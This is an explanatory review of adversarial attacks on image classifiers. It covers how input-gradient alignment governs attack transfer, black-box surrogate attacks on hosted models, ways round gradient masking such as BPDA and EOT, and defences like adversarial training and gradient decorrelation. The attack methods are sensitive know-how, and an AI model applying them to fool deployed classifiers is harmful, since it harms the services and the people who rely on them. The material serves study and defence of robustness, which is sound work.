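# Gradient alignment and the transfer of adversarial attacks, and defences that decorrelate input gradients

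## What are input gradients and transferred attacks?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied cases are images, where a change too faint for a person to notice can make a model switch from the correct label to a wrong one. An image altered to fool one model often fools another, even if the attacker never had access to the second model. One family of defences tries to prevent this by training models that are fooled by different changes to the input.

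### Loss, gradient and budget

An image classifier takes a list of pixel values $x$ and assigns a probability to each possible label. The loss $L(x, y)$ measures how badly those probabilities fit the correct label $y$. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. It is near zero when that probability is close to one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

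Attackers use the input gradient, $\nabla_x L(x, y)$, to decide how to change an image. It has one entry per pixel, which records how fast the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter, and together the entries point in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Backpropagation, which also computes the gradients for training, computes the input gradient in one forward and one backward pass through the network.

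Without a limit, the attacker could replace the whole image, so researchers set a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change they allow. The L-infinity norm measures a change by its largest single entry, so a budget of 0.1 lets every pixel value change by up to 0.1. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change across all pixels. Changing three pixel values by 0.1 each gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of about 0.17. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by 0.1 gives the same L-infinity size but an L2 size of nearly 39, so budgets in the two norms are not directly comparable.

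With an adversarial patch, the attacker can instead change only a small region of the image but may put anything in it, as with a printed sticker on a road sign. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, include this kind of restriction in the ordinary optimisation problem by setting the lower and upper bounds of every pixel outside the region to its original value.

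### One step and many steps

The simplest attack reads the gradient once. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

Only the signs of the gradient matter under an L-infinity limit, because it bounds the change to each pixel separately and the attacker loses nothing by changing every pixel by the maximum amount. An L2 limit bounds the combined size of the changes across all pixels, so the attacker instead divides the gradient by its L2 length and takes a step of size $\varepsilon$. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists this variant as the "Fast Gradient L2" method.

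For example, a model might classify the three-pixel image $x = (0.6, 0.3, 0.5)$ by computing the score $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 1.5$ and picking the correct label when the score is positive. The score is 0.2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.55 on the correct label. The input gradient of the loss is about $(-1.35, 0.90, -0.45)$, with signs $(-1, +1, -1)$. Adding $\varepsilon = 0.1$ times these signs gives the attacked image $(0.5, 0.4, 0.4)$. The score falls to $-0.4$ and the probability to 0.40, so the model now gets the image wrong.

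The score fell by 0.6, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Goodfellow and colleagues write this as $\varepsilon m n$, for $n$ pixels with average weight size $m$. The drop grows with $n$ even though the limit on each pixel's change, $\varepsilon$, stays the same. With 784 pixels and the same average weight, the score would fall by about 157. Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why invisible changes may have large effects.

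Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big), \qquad x^0 = x \text{ or a random point nearby}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a small step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. In the three-pixel case with $\alpha = 0.04$, three steps would carry the first pixel from 0.60 to 0.48, and the projection puts it back at 0.50. The toy model is linear, so PGD ends exactly where FGSM did. In a deep network the gradient changes direction between steps, so recomputing it helps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no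 other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they could not rule out rare, isolated points with a far higher loss.

### What the attacker can see

All of this assumes a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the target's weights and can compute its gradients. Companies that serve a model over the internet usually keep the weights secret. A query-based attack instead sends the target many slightly different inputs and observes either the scores for each label or only the winning label. A transfer attack may not need to query the target while building the adversarial input. The attacker trains or downloads another model for the same task, called the surrogate, runs FGSM or PGD on it, and submits the result to the target. Keeping the weights secret and limiting queries don't prevent such an attack, which is why transfer matters so much for hosted models.

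Suppose a second model scores images by $2x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3 - 2.3$. It gives the original three-pixel image 0.2 and the attacked one $-0.1$, so the attack transfers. The attack's change to the second pixel raises this model's score, but its changes to the other two pixels lower the score by more.

Attacks often transfer poorly between real networks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked 1,000 images using a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, as the surrogate and an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Iterated FGSM, which is PGD without the random start, fooled the ResNet-50 on 99.6% of the images. It fooled VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on 36.5%, and a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different, on 7.5%. Single-step FGSM did worse on the surrogate (49.2%) but better on the other two (54.6% and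 11.9%), apparently because many steps fit the image to peculiarities of the surrogate. Attackers have found ways to improve transfer, such as averaging gradients over nearby points. GRA, a later method in the same benchmark, fooled VGG-16 on 84.6% of the images and the vision transformer on 46.3%. Low transfer under a plain attack is therefore weak evidence that two models are hard to attack through one another.

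### The discovery of transfer, 2013 to 2016

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used a general-purpose optimiser to look for the smallest L2 change that would produce a chosen wrong label, then tested the resulting examples on other networks. In one experiment, they split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained two networks on one half and a third on the other. Examples built against the first network caused an error rate of 26.2% on the second network, which was trained on the same half, and 5.9% on the third. Ordinary test error was about 2%. When they scaled up the same changes from 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel (root mean square), the error rates rose to 98% and 43%. Random noise of that size caused an error rate under 3%.

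Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples lie in low-probability pockets scattered densely through the space of images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues objected that two networks would have no reason to share such pockets. They argued that adversarial examples transfer because a change needs only to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the target's gradient, and because networks trained for the same task learn similar weights. In support, they reported that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, the two chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

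*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are not linear between an image and its adversarial version. It examined piecewise linear networks, and the FGSM direction passed through more linear pieces than a random direction did, whereas the linear account predicts a single piece. The weaker claim that the gradient at the image gives a useful direction still holds, since FGSM works.

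Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) made transfer a practical attack in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They targeted a digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind without seeing its weights. They used the target to label a small set of images, trained a surrogate on those labels, and used the surrogate's derivatives to generate new images to label the same way. After repeating this process, they built adversarial images on the surrogate, and the target misclassified 84.24% of them. They also found that the signs of the surrogate's input gradients matched the target's far more often than expected by chance, an early measurement of what later work calls gradient alignment.

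*Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), a companion paper, showed that attacks also transfer between models that are not neural networks. A support vector machine misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial digits made for a logistic regression, and a decision tree misclassified 87.42%. With 800 queries to each, the same team caused error rates of 96.19% on a classifier hosted by Amazon and 88.94% on one hosted by Google. The team had asked the services to train these digit classifiers, and the perturbations, limited to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, were large enough to see. The experiments show that keeping a model's weights secret offers little protection by itself, but they are weaker evidence about large models under tight perturbation limits.

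### Defences and the tools that test them

Adversarial training is the standard against which researchers measure other defences. At each training step the defender attacks the current model and trains it on the results, which amounts to choosing weights that minimise the worst loss within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

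With PGD as the inner attack, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% robust accuracy (the share of attacked images that a model still classifies correctly) under white-box attack and over 64% under transfer attack. They tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Because of this gap, a robustness figure is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack produced it. The 46% figure has held up well. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) report 47% for the method, while the accuracy of most rival defences in their study fell sharply.

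Ensembles and quantised networks also recur in work on gradient similarity. An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs the defender averages, puts to a vote or picks from at random. Quantisation means storing a network's weights and activations in fewer bits, say 8 or 4 instead of 32, so that it runs faster and fits on small devices. The rounding slightly changes the network's function and also affects its gradient. Rounding is a step function, so its exact derivative is zero almost everywhere.

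When the gradient is zero, FGSM has no direction to follow, even though the adversarial images may all still exist. This is called gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues, in their work on hosted models, trained a network against small perturbations only. FGSM run directly on that network with a larger budget succeeded 10.12% of the time, while images transferred from an undefended surrogate succeeded 38.54% of the time. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, so a result like this shows that the gradients are a poor guide to the adversarial images. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking, such as an attack that falls short of complete success even with an unlimited budget. Masking can also arise by accident. When a model puts almost all its probability on the correct label, the cross-entropy gradient can round to exactly zero in ordinary computer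 arithmetic.

Attackers have two general repairs. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no useful derivative. The attacker runs the defended model as it is on the forward pass and, on the backward pass only, replaces the awkward step with a smooth stand-in. For a filter $g$ that leaves images nearly unchanged, the stand-in can be the identity, so that the gradient of $f(g(x))$ becomes simply the gradient of $f$ evaluated at $g(x)$. Rounding yields to the same trick. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If a defence draws a random transformation $t$ for each input, a single gradient reflects a single draw, and the attacker averages many:

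$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\, L(t(x), y) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(t_i(x), y)$$

More samples improve the gradient estimate at the current image. However, *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) points out that they give no information about the gradient at nearby images.

An attacker designs an adaptive attack around a particular defence, which takes judgement and is slow. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines a defence that randomly masks parts of an image and then reconstructs it. The defence's inventors had tested it with BPDA but had not averaged over the random masks. The adaptive attack combined BPDA with EOT, which does this averaging.

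AutoAttack is an off-the-shelf alternative. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) built it from two versions of PGD that set their own step size, a third gradient attack that searches for small perturbations, and Square Attack, which uses only queries and so still works when gradients are masked. On more than 50 published models, AutoAttack nearly always found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. Croce and Hein offer it as a minimum test for new defences, and a defence that passes may still fail against an attack designed specifically for that defence.

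### Two promises

Defences that decorrelate input gradients train models to have dissimilar gradients. Such a defence can have either of two goals. The first is to make attacks computed on one model fail on another, which is useful when the attacker has only one of them, such as a published full-precision network whose quantised version runs in a product. The second is to make a system built from several such models resist an attacker who has all of the system's weights.

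Preventing attacks from transferring between models does not guarantee robustness against an attacker who knows both models. For example, if one model uses only the first pixel and another uses only the second, their gradients are orthogonal, and an FGSM attack on either model does not affect the other. But an attacker who knows both models can change both pixels within the same L-infinity budget and fool both models at once.

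In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an ensemble of twelve networks that differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble's error rate was 87.9% on adversarial digits aimed at a single member and 91.1% on digits aimed at all twelve. Nobody had trained the networks to differ, so the ensemble resisted neither attack. Decorrelation training aims to lower both error rates. Transferring attacks from one member can test whether it lowers the first, but only an adaptive white-box attack on the whole system can test whether it lowers the second.

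## Why does gradient alignment make an attack transfer?

When an attacker makes a small change to an image to raise the surrogate's loss, the effect on the target depends on the angle between the two models' input gradients.

### The first-order calculation

Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the input gradients of the surrogate and the target at the same image, and let $L_t$ be the target's loss. A small change $\delta$ to the image alters the target's loss by roughly the dot product of the change and the gradient:

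$$L_t(x+\delta, y) \approx L_t(x, y) + \delta \cdot g_t$$

With an L2 budget of $\varepsilon$, the best single step against the surrogate is $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_s / \|g_s\|_2$. Substituting it gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta L_t \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2 \cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker, who has the target's weights, would step along $g_t$ and gain $\varepsilon\|g_t\|_2$, so $\cos\theta$ is the fraction of that gain that the transfer attacker gets. To match the white-box attacker, the transfer attacker needs a step $1/\cos\theta$ times as long, which is 4 times at a cosine of 0.25 and 20 times at 0.05. At a cosine of zero the step has no first-order effect on the target's loss, and at a negative cosine it lowers the loss.

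The two three-pixel classifiers from earlier have weights $(3, -2, 1)$ and $(2, 1, 2)$, and the cosine between them is 0.53. To bring the second model's score from 0.2 to zero, an attacker who knows its weights must move the image by an L2 distance of 0.067, while one who steps along the first model's gradient must move it by 0.125.

A cosine of 0.05 is small but far larger than chance would produce. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 pixel values, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.003 in absolute value. A transferred step at 0.05 therefore has roughly 20 times the first-order effect of random noise of the same length. The calculation uses only the slope of the loss at the clean image. A budget 20 times larger may carry the image well beyond the region where that slope predicts the loss accurately, so the attacker could need a larger or smaller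 budget than calculated.

### The same result for other budgets

Under an L-infinity limit, an FGSM step on the surrogate raises the target's loss by

$$\Delta L_t \approx \varepsilon \sum_i \mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i})\, g_{t,i} = \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_1\,(2A - 1)$$

where $\|g_t\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute entries of the target's gradient and $A$ is the share of that sum on pixels where the two models' signs agree. The white-box gain is $\varepsilon\|g_t\|_1$, so $2A-1$ plays the role that the cosine plays for L2. The three-pixel models agree on the first and third pixels, which carry 4/5 of the second model's total weight, so the attacker gets 60% of the white-box gain.

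Agreement on a pixel thus counts in proportion to the size of the target's gradient there. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) ran FGSM on digit, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers with the correct sign on only some of the pixels and a random sign on the rest. Correct signs on the 30% of pixels with the largest gradients were enough for a misclassification rate of about 70%. The weighting may matter more for models trained to be robust. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that these models' gradient entries cluster much more tightly around zero than those of ordinary models, which suggests that they effectively ignore many pixels and that a wrong sign on those pixels would barely weaken the attack.

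The cosine and the sign measure can disagree. Suppose the surrogate's gradient over two pixels is $(1, 3)$ and the target's is $(3, -1)$. The gradients are orthogonal, so an L2 step along the surrogate's gradient doesn't change the target's loss to first order. The sign step is $(+\varepsilon, +\varepsilon)$, which raises the target's loss by $2\varepsilon$, half of the white-box gain of $4\varepsilon$. An FGSM attack can therefore transfer between models with orthogonal gradients, even when both models are linear.

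The discrepancy arises because taking signs changes the direction of the step. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) shows that the cosine between a sign step and its gradient is $\|g\|_1 / (\sqrt{n}\,\|g\|_2)$ when the gradient has $n$ non-zero entries. This equals 1 if all entries have the same size, about 0.8 if they follow a normal distribution, and close to $1/\sqrt{n}$ if one entry dominates. The more uneven the entries are, the less we can infer from the cosine between two models' gradients about attacks with an L-infinity budget, which most of the literature uses.

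### The three quantities of Demontis and colleagues

Demontis and colleagues used the L2 calculation to explain why the cosine had correlated with transfer in earlier experiments. They measure transfer by the target's loss on the attacked image and attribute it to the size of the target's input gradients, the alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients, and the variability of the surrogate's loss.

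The size of the target's gradients, $\|g_t\|$, limits how much any attacker can raise the loss to first order, whichever surrogate they use. A target with large gradients may misclassify an input after a tiny change even when alignment is low. Demontis and colleagues show that stronger weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, shrinks a neural network's input gradients and lowers its error under attack. They warn against comparing gradient sizes across different learning algorithms, and one reason for caution is that gradient size depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. Multiplying all the scores by ten leaves every decision unchanged, but with their loss, which is minus the score of the correct class, it makes the gradient ten times larger. The rise in loss needed to change the label also grows tenfold, so the classifier is no easier to fool.

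Alignment is the cosine from the first-order calculation. It is measured between two models, so it can rank surrogates for a given target, even when the surrogates are of different types. An attacker without the target's weights cannot compute it directly, so it is more useful to researchers and defenders than to someone choosing a surrogate.

Variability concerns what would happen if the attacker had trained the surrogate on a different sample of data. Demontis and colleagues measure it as the variance of the surrogate's loss at a given point over training sets $D$ drawn from the same distribution:

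$$V(x, y) = \mathbb{E}_D\big[L_s(x,y)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[L_s(x,y)\big]^2$$

If the variance is large, an iterative attack may climb to a peak that exists only because of the particular training sample. The attacked image may then fail to fool even a model of the same type trained on other data. Complex models tend to have higher variance, and Demontis and colleagues conclude that simpler models usually make better surrogates.

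The one-step formula doesn't include variability or the size of the surrogate's gradient, since the attacker divides by that size. So if surrogates with smaller gradients and flatter losses transfer better, it must be because they change the direction of the attack, especially over many steps. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) further trained a surrogate to agree with another model's predictions. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the surrogate's gradients shrank, most of all at images that PGD had already attacked. Attacks from this surrogate transferred better. The study links the improvement to the smoother loss, but the extra training also changed what the surrogate had learned, so the comparison does not isolate smoothness.

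*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) derives an inequality that connects transfer to the flatness of the surrogate's loss around the attacked image and to the largest gap between the surrogate's and the target's losses in that neighbourhood. The attacker can improve flatness but cannot measure the gap, so a flat peak on the surrogate helps only if the target's loss is also high there.

### Orthogonal gradients and a curved loss

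The first-order account fails when the target's gradient changes direction within the budget. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the distances moved along two perpendicular directions, and suppose that the target's loss changes by

$$\Delta L_t = a\,d_2 + \frac{b}{2}\,d_1^2$$

with $a$ and $b$ positive. At the clean image, the target's gradient points along $d_2$ with length $a$. If the surrogate's gradient points along $d_1$, the alignment is exactly zero and the first-order formula predicts no gain. But a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $d_1$ raises the target's loss by $b\varepsilon^2/2$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 20$, the gains are:

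| Budget | Step along the target's gradient | Step along the surrogate's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The two steps raise the target's loss equally when $\varepsilon = 2a/b$. Beyond that, the orthogonal step raises it more, because the target's gradient turns towards $d_1$ as the image moves. After a distance of 0.05 along $d_1$, the gradient is $(1, 1)$, whose cosine with the surrogate's gradient is 0.71. Measuring alignment only at the clean image would miss this change. If $b$ were negative, the curvature would work against the attacker, and the same step would lower the target's loss.

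To limit this effect, one needs a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. A loss is $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. A smaller $\beta$ means a smoother loss, and $\beta = 0$ means a linear one. For a $\beta$-smooth loss, the first-order formula is off by at most $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$, so

$$\Delta L_t \le \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\cos\theta + \frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

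In the example, $\beta = b$, so the orthogonal step gains the full $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$. Low alignment shrinks only the first term. Halving the budget halves that term and quarters the second, so orthogonal gradients are most informative about transfer at small budgets.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested the effect of curvature by computing the best perturbation for a small digit classifier under a second-order approximation. This perturbation lay almost exactly along the gradient, and the best perturbation orthogonal to the gradient did not fool the network. The straight-line account was therefore adequate for that network. The test required a smooth activation function because a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), the most common kind, is piecewise linear in its input. Its scores have no curvature within a piece, but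 its gradient jumps between pieces, so no finite $\beta$ covers the whole input space.

### Upper and lower bounds on transfer

Yang and colleagues turned these observations into bounds on the probability of transfer in *TRS* (2021), named after the ensemble training method that the paper also proposes. They count an untargeted attack as transferring if both models classify the clean image correctly and both misclassify the attacked one. Both bounds assume an L2 budget and a $\beta$-smooth loss for each model. The upper bound also assumes that no input gradient is longer than $B$ anywhere. It is

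$$P_{\text{transfer}} \le \frac{\xi_s + \xi_t}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\Big(1 + \sqrt{(1+\bar S)/2}\Big) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

and it holds only if the denominator is positive. The terms are:

- $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$, the mean losses of the surrogate and the target on clean images.
- $\ell_{\min}$, the smallest loss that either model gives to any wrong label on any clean image. It is large when both models confidently reject every wrong label.
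- $\bar S$, the largest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels.
- $\varepsilon B$, the most that a step within the budget can change the loss to first order.
- $\beta\varepsilon^2$, an allowance for curvature.

If two gradients are at an angle $\theta$, any perturbation makes an angle of at least $\theta/2$ with one of them. On that model, the first-order rise in the true label's loss is at most $\varepsilon B\cos(\theta/2)$. The square root appears because $\cos(\theta/2)$ equals $\sqrt{(1+\cos\theta)/2}$. The attack may also lower a wrong label's loss by up to $\varepsilon B$, which accounts for the 1 in the bracket. For the attack to succeed on both models despite these limits, at least one model must already have had a fairly high loss on the clean image. Markov's inequality bounds how often that happens, since a non-negative quantity with mean $\xi$ reaches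 a threshold $t$ with probability at most $\xi/t$.

The bound depends only weakly on alignment. As $\bar S$ falls from 1 to 0, the bracket falls from 2 to 1.71. Suppose each model has a mean clean loss of 0.05, with $\ell_{\min} = 4$ and $\varepsilon B = 1$. With little curvature ($\beta\varepsilon^2 = 0.2$), the bound falls from 5.6% for perfectly aligned gradients to 4.8% for orthogonal ones. With more curvature ($\beta\varepsilon^2 = 1.8$), it falls from 50% to 20%. If $\beta\varepsilon^2$ is 2.5, the denominator is negative even for orthogonal gradients, and the theorem gives no limit.

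This is the formal reason why low alignment must be combined with smoothness. *TRS* gives the example of two decision boundaries that run very close together yet are orthogonal almost everywhere, like two fine staircases climbing the same slope, with one rising wherever the other is flat. A perturbation that crosses one boundary soon crosses the other, even though the local gradients are orthogonal. The sharp corners make this possible, and a small $\beta$ rules them out. In the paper's experiments, ensembles trained only for low cosine similarity between gradients did much worse under iterative white-box attacks than ensembles also trained for smoothness.

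The lower bound has more terms:

$$P_{\text{transfer}} \ge (1-\alpha) - (\eta_s+\eta_t) - \frac{\varepsilon(1+\alpha) - c_s(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c_t} - \frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}{\varepsilon - c_t}\sqrt{2 - 2\underline S}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attack's failure rate on the surrogate, $\eta_s$ and $\eta_t$ are the models' ordinary error rates, and $\underline S$ is the smallest cosine over all inputs and labels. For each image, the rise in the true label's loss needed for a wrong label to win, divided by the length of the gradient, is roughly how far the image must move along the gradient. The surrogate's term $c_s$ is the shortest such distance over all images, minus an allowance for curvature, and the target's term $c_t$ is the longest, plus an allowance. The proof requires the budget to exceed $c_t$.

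If the attack always succeeds on the surrogate and neither model makes ordinary errors, the bound simplifies to

$$P_{\text{transfer}} \ge \frac{c_s - c_t - \varepsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline S}}{\varepsilon - c_t}$$

Yang and colleagues summarise the bound as $C - k\sqrt{1-\underline S}$ with positive constants, so higher alignment guarantees more transfer. However, the guarantee rarely applies, because the simplified form is positive only if every image is harder to attack on the surrogate than the most resistant image is on the target. Even if the two models are identical, so that every successful attack transfers, the bound is never above zero because $c_s$ cannot exceed $c_t$. For example, if $c_s$ is 90% of the budget, $c_t$ is 10% and the smallest cosine is 0.8, the bound guarantees a transfer rate of 19%. A positive bound also requires the smallest cosine to be above 0.5 unless $c_t$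 is negative, because $c_s$ cannot exceed the budget.

The upper bound has a similar weakness. One clean image that either model confidently misclassifies brings $\ell_{\min}$ close to zero, which makes the denominator negative for all but the smallest perturbation budgets. Real classifiers make such errors, and most use ReLUs, so neither bound gives a usable number for them. The bounds are still useful for showing which factors affect transfer and in which direction. Greater smoothness lowers the upper bound and raises the lower one, so transfer depends more closely on alignment. Smoothness therefore helps a defender mainly when alignment is low.

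Later work has kept these assumptions. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) restates the upper bound with a separate smoothness constant and gradient limit for each model. This matters for a hosted model, because the defender controls only the target's constants and the attacker picks the surrogate. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence built from several input filters, also assumes smooth models and bounded gradients. For attacks on multimodal language models, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) proves that its method of matching image features beats a simpler one on the target after a single step, if the step is small enough and the target's gradient doesn't change too quickly.

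### Shared adversarial subspaces

Even in a linear model, the steepest direction is only one of many that can produce an adversarial example. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) found cosines close to zero between the gradients of large image classifiers, although adversarial images still transferred between them. Tramèr and colleagues' partial explanation is that two models can share many adversarial directions without sharing the steepest one.

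If an attacker's budget is $m$ times the smallest budget that fools a linear model, any direction whose cosine with the gradient is at least $1/m$ also works. Tramèr and colleagues asked how many such directions can be orthogonal to one another. There can be at most $m^2$, because the squared cosines between the gradient and a set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. If the input has enough dimensions, the attacker can reach this limit, rounded down to a whole number $k$, by choosing $k$ orthogonal directions that contribute equally to the gradient. Each then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with the gradient, which is at least $1/m$. For example, an attacker with 5 times the minimum budget has 25 orthogonal directions that fool the model.

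The same argument extends to two models. If the budget is $m$ times the minimum needed to fool each model and their gradients have cosine $c$, up to $m^2(1+c)/2$ orthogonal directions fool both. Making identical gradients orthogonal therefore removes only about half of the shared directions, reducing the maximum from 25 to 12 when $m = 5$. *Minimal Cascade Gradient Smoothing for Fast Transferable Preemptive Adversarial Defense* (2024) proves the narrower result that a positive cosine guarantees a single shared direction.

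Even when shared directions exist, they are hard to find from the surrogate alone. An attacker can build $k$ directions around the surrogate's gradient, but their average first-order gain on the target is $\varepsilon\|g_t\|_2\cos\theta/\sqrt{k}$. If the gradients are orthogonal, this average is zero because some directions raise the target's loss and others lower it by the same total amount. The attacker would need several attempts, or some information about the target, to find the directions that raise its loss.

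Tramèr and colleagues tested the construction on MNIST with an L2 budget of 5, which allows easily visible perturbations of about 0.18 per pixel. For two fully connected networks, an average of 44 orthogonal directions per image fooled the surrogate, and 25 of those also fooled the target. Random perturbations from the space they span fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2, although random perturbations from the spanned space still fooled the target 63% of the time. The size of the shared space therefore depends on the architecture. The large budget also inflates it, because the number of directions grows with the square of the budget.

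They also measured how far apart the models' decision boundaries are. Along the adversarial direction, the surrogate's boundary was an average L2 distance of 1.64 from the clean image, and the boundary of an undefended target was 0.32 from the surrogate's. For an adversarially trained target, the gap was 0.63. A perturbation of length 5 overshoots the surrogate's boundary by far more than either gap, so it usually crosses the target's boundary too. The experiment used an early form of adversarial training, so it probably understates the effect of PGD-based training.

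Models trained on the same task can be vulnerable in different directions. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A quadratic model can use this pattern to predict the digit perfectly, but a linear model cannot use it. Both models remained easy to fool, the linear one by ordinary gradient steps and the quadratic one by changes to the two central pixels, but neither attack transferred. An attacker had to combine the two changes to fool both models.

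## How well does measured alignment predict transfer?

For a small L2 step on a fixed target model, the cosine between the surrogate's and target's input gradients equals the fraction of the white-box increase in loss that a transferred attack achieves. Real attacks take many steps and allow larger perturbations, and researchers usually report the number of misclassified images, which need not rise in proportion to the loss. Several studies have measured how closely the cosine tracks transfer under these conditions.

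### Correlations across models and training runs

Demontis and colleagues compared classifiers that tell 8s from 9s in MNIST. They used linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic regression, ridge classifiers and small fully connected networks, each with strong and with weak regularisation. They trained surrogates and targets on separate sets of 5,900 images, over ten random splits. For each surrogate-target pair, they averaged the cosine over unmodified test images and compared this average with two measures of transfer.

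They first correlated the cosine with the similarity between the perturbation optimised on the surrogate and the one optimised on the target. The correlation was statistically significant, but part of it was to be expected because three of the five model families are linear. The best L2 perturbation against a linear model lies along its gradient, apart from the effect of pixel limits, so comparing the perturbations for two linear models is almost the same as comparing their gradients.

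They then divided the target's error rate under the transferred attack by its error rate under a white-box attack, with an L2 budget of 1. This ratio also rose significantly with the cosine, which is better evidence because the ratio is based on the target's actual mistakes. Dividing by the white-box error also cancels much of the difference between easy and hard targets. The ratio is less informative at large budgets, where both error rates approach 100% and the ratio approaches one regardless of the cosine.

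The pattern also held on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that the team described by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but could not remove any, since removing one might break the app. This is an L1 budget, for which the cosine is only an approximate guide. In experiments on poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training data, some error ratios exceeded one, meaning that attacks built on the surrogate did more damage than attacks built on the target. A cosine cannot exceed one, so alignment alone cannot explain this. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a smoother surrogate sometimes leads the optimiser to a better solution.

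Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, tracked alignment and transfer during training. They trained five convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs, or passes through the training data, and saved each surrogate after every epoch. They used every second saved version to attack separately trained targets of the same five architectures, with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. In all 25 surrogate-target pairings, the target's accuracy under attack tended to be lower when the average gradient cosine was higher. The correlations ranged from −0.53 to −0.99, with a median of −0.69, so in a typical pairing the cosine accounted for a little under half of the variance in accuracy.

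All 25 correlations were significant at p < 0.001, but successive epochs of one training run are not independent observations. The training schedule cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 30, and both alignment and transfer rose sharply just afterwards. If both rose because of the cut, that could explain much of the correlation.

When surrogates were trained past their best epochs, transfer got worse, while alignment often stayed high. For example, a momentum attack, which adds a running average of earlier gradients to each step, reduced a ResNet-18 target's accuracy to 2.23% with a partly trained ResNet-18 surrogate, but only to 15.63% with a fully trained one. For a GoogLeNet target, the figures were 5.62% and 26.64%. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the difference partly to curvature, since the surrogate's loss was least curved around the best epoch in four of the five architectures.

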